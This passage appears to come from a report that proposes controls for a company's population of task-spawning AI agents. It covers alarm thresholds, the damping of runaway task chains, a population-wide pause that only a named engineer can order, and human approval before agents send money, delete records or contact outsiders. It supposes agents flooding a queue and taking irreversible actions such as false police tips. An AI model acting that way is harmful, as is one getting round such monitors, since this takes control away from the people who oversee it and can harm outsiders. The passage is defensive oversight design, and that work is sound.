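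A wider pause begins when more than 600 tasks are waiting. The queue then holds every new task that an agent creates, but people can still submit urgent ones. Agents finish their current step and stop at a point where they can safely resume. The pause also applies to any agents they have started.

Suppose a fault adds five extra tasks a minute at first and doubles every five minutes. Ignoring random variation, and with no damping or pause, events would unfold like this:

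| Minutes after the fault begins | What happens |
|---|---|
| 16 | S passes 56, the level for local damping |
| 17 | S passes 90, and the page goes out |
| 27 | More than 600 tasks are waiting |
| 37 | An engineer who needs 20 minutes acts, with about 5,000 tasks waiting |
| 42 | The queue is full |

Without damping, an engineer who responds in 20 minutes would be just in time, but one who needs 50 minutes, as AWS's engineers did to find the source of their 2025 outage, would be 25 minutes too late. Damping and the wider pause are meant to cover these slower responses.

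Damping ends when S has stayed below 28 for ten minutes. The gap between 56, where damping starts, and 28 keeps it from switching on and off repeatedly. The software also caps S at 150. S falls by only about 20 a minute in normal conditions, so without the cap a large fault could keep damping on for hours. Held tasks return at 20 a minute, well within the agents' spare capacity of 50. The wider pause ends only when a person has recorded a cause, and the company then restarts one team's agents at a time.

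Each team has a person responsible for its agents, but one named engineer on each shift can pause the whole population without asking the teams. That engineer also receives reports of earlier warnings, because OpenAI's responders in July 2026 lacked some of what their colleagues had already found. If the agents belonged to different companies, the queue's operator could refuse their tasks but could not stop their work elsewhere. Reid and colleagues note that no organisation can yet halt agents across platforms.

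The queue design would not detect a single false police tip or mistaken payment, and these actions are irreversible. Agents therefore need separate approval before they send money, delete records or contact outsiders.

### Which choices rest on evidence

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| A CUSUM on total requests | Evidence: proofs and simulations, but not tests on agent populations |
| Alarm levels of 56 and 90 | Calculation that assumes independent readings and a known baseline |
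| Holding tasks before paging | Analogy with load shedding and route-flap damping |
| Limits of ten tasks per family and 600 waiting tasks | Judgement |
| About one false page a month | Analogy with Google's limit for on-call engineers |
| Restarting only after someone finds a cause | Untested proposal by Tomašev and colleagues |
| One agent with authority over a team's safety | Evidence: experiments with teams of nine |
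| One person with authority over the population | Analogy with those experiments, and lessons from past incidents |
| Approval before irreversible actions | Nagaraj and Lee's argument for prevention, and similar practice at Anthropic |

The alarm levels are the easiest of these to test. Because tasks create other tasks, successive readings will be correlated, and the real false-alarm rate will probably be higher than the calculated one. The company can run the rules for 30 days in a test mode that holds no tasks and only records what the rules would have done. If nothing goes wrong, it should see about 30 damping alarms. More than about 40 would suggest that the levels are too low, and the company could reset them by resampling its own data in blocks. It can also start a harmless, strictly limited chain of tasks to check that damping holds the right family and that the page reaches someone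 who knows they have the authority to act.
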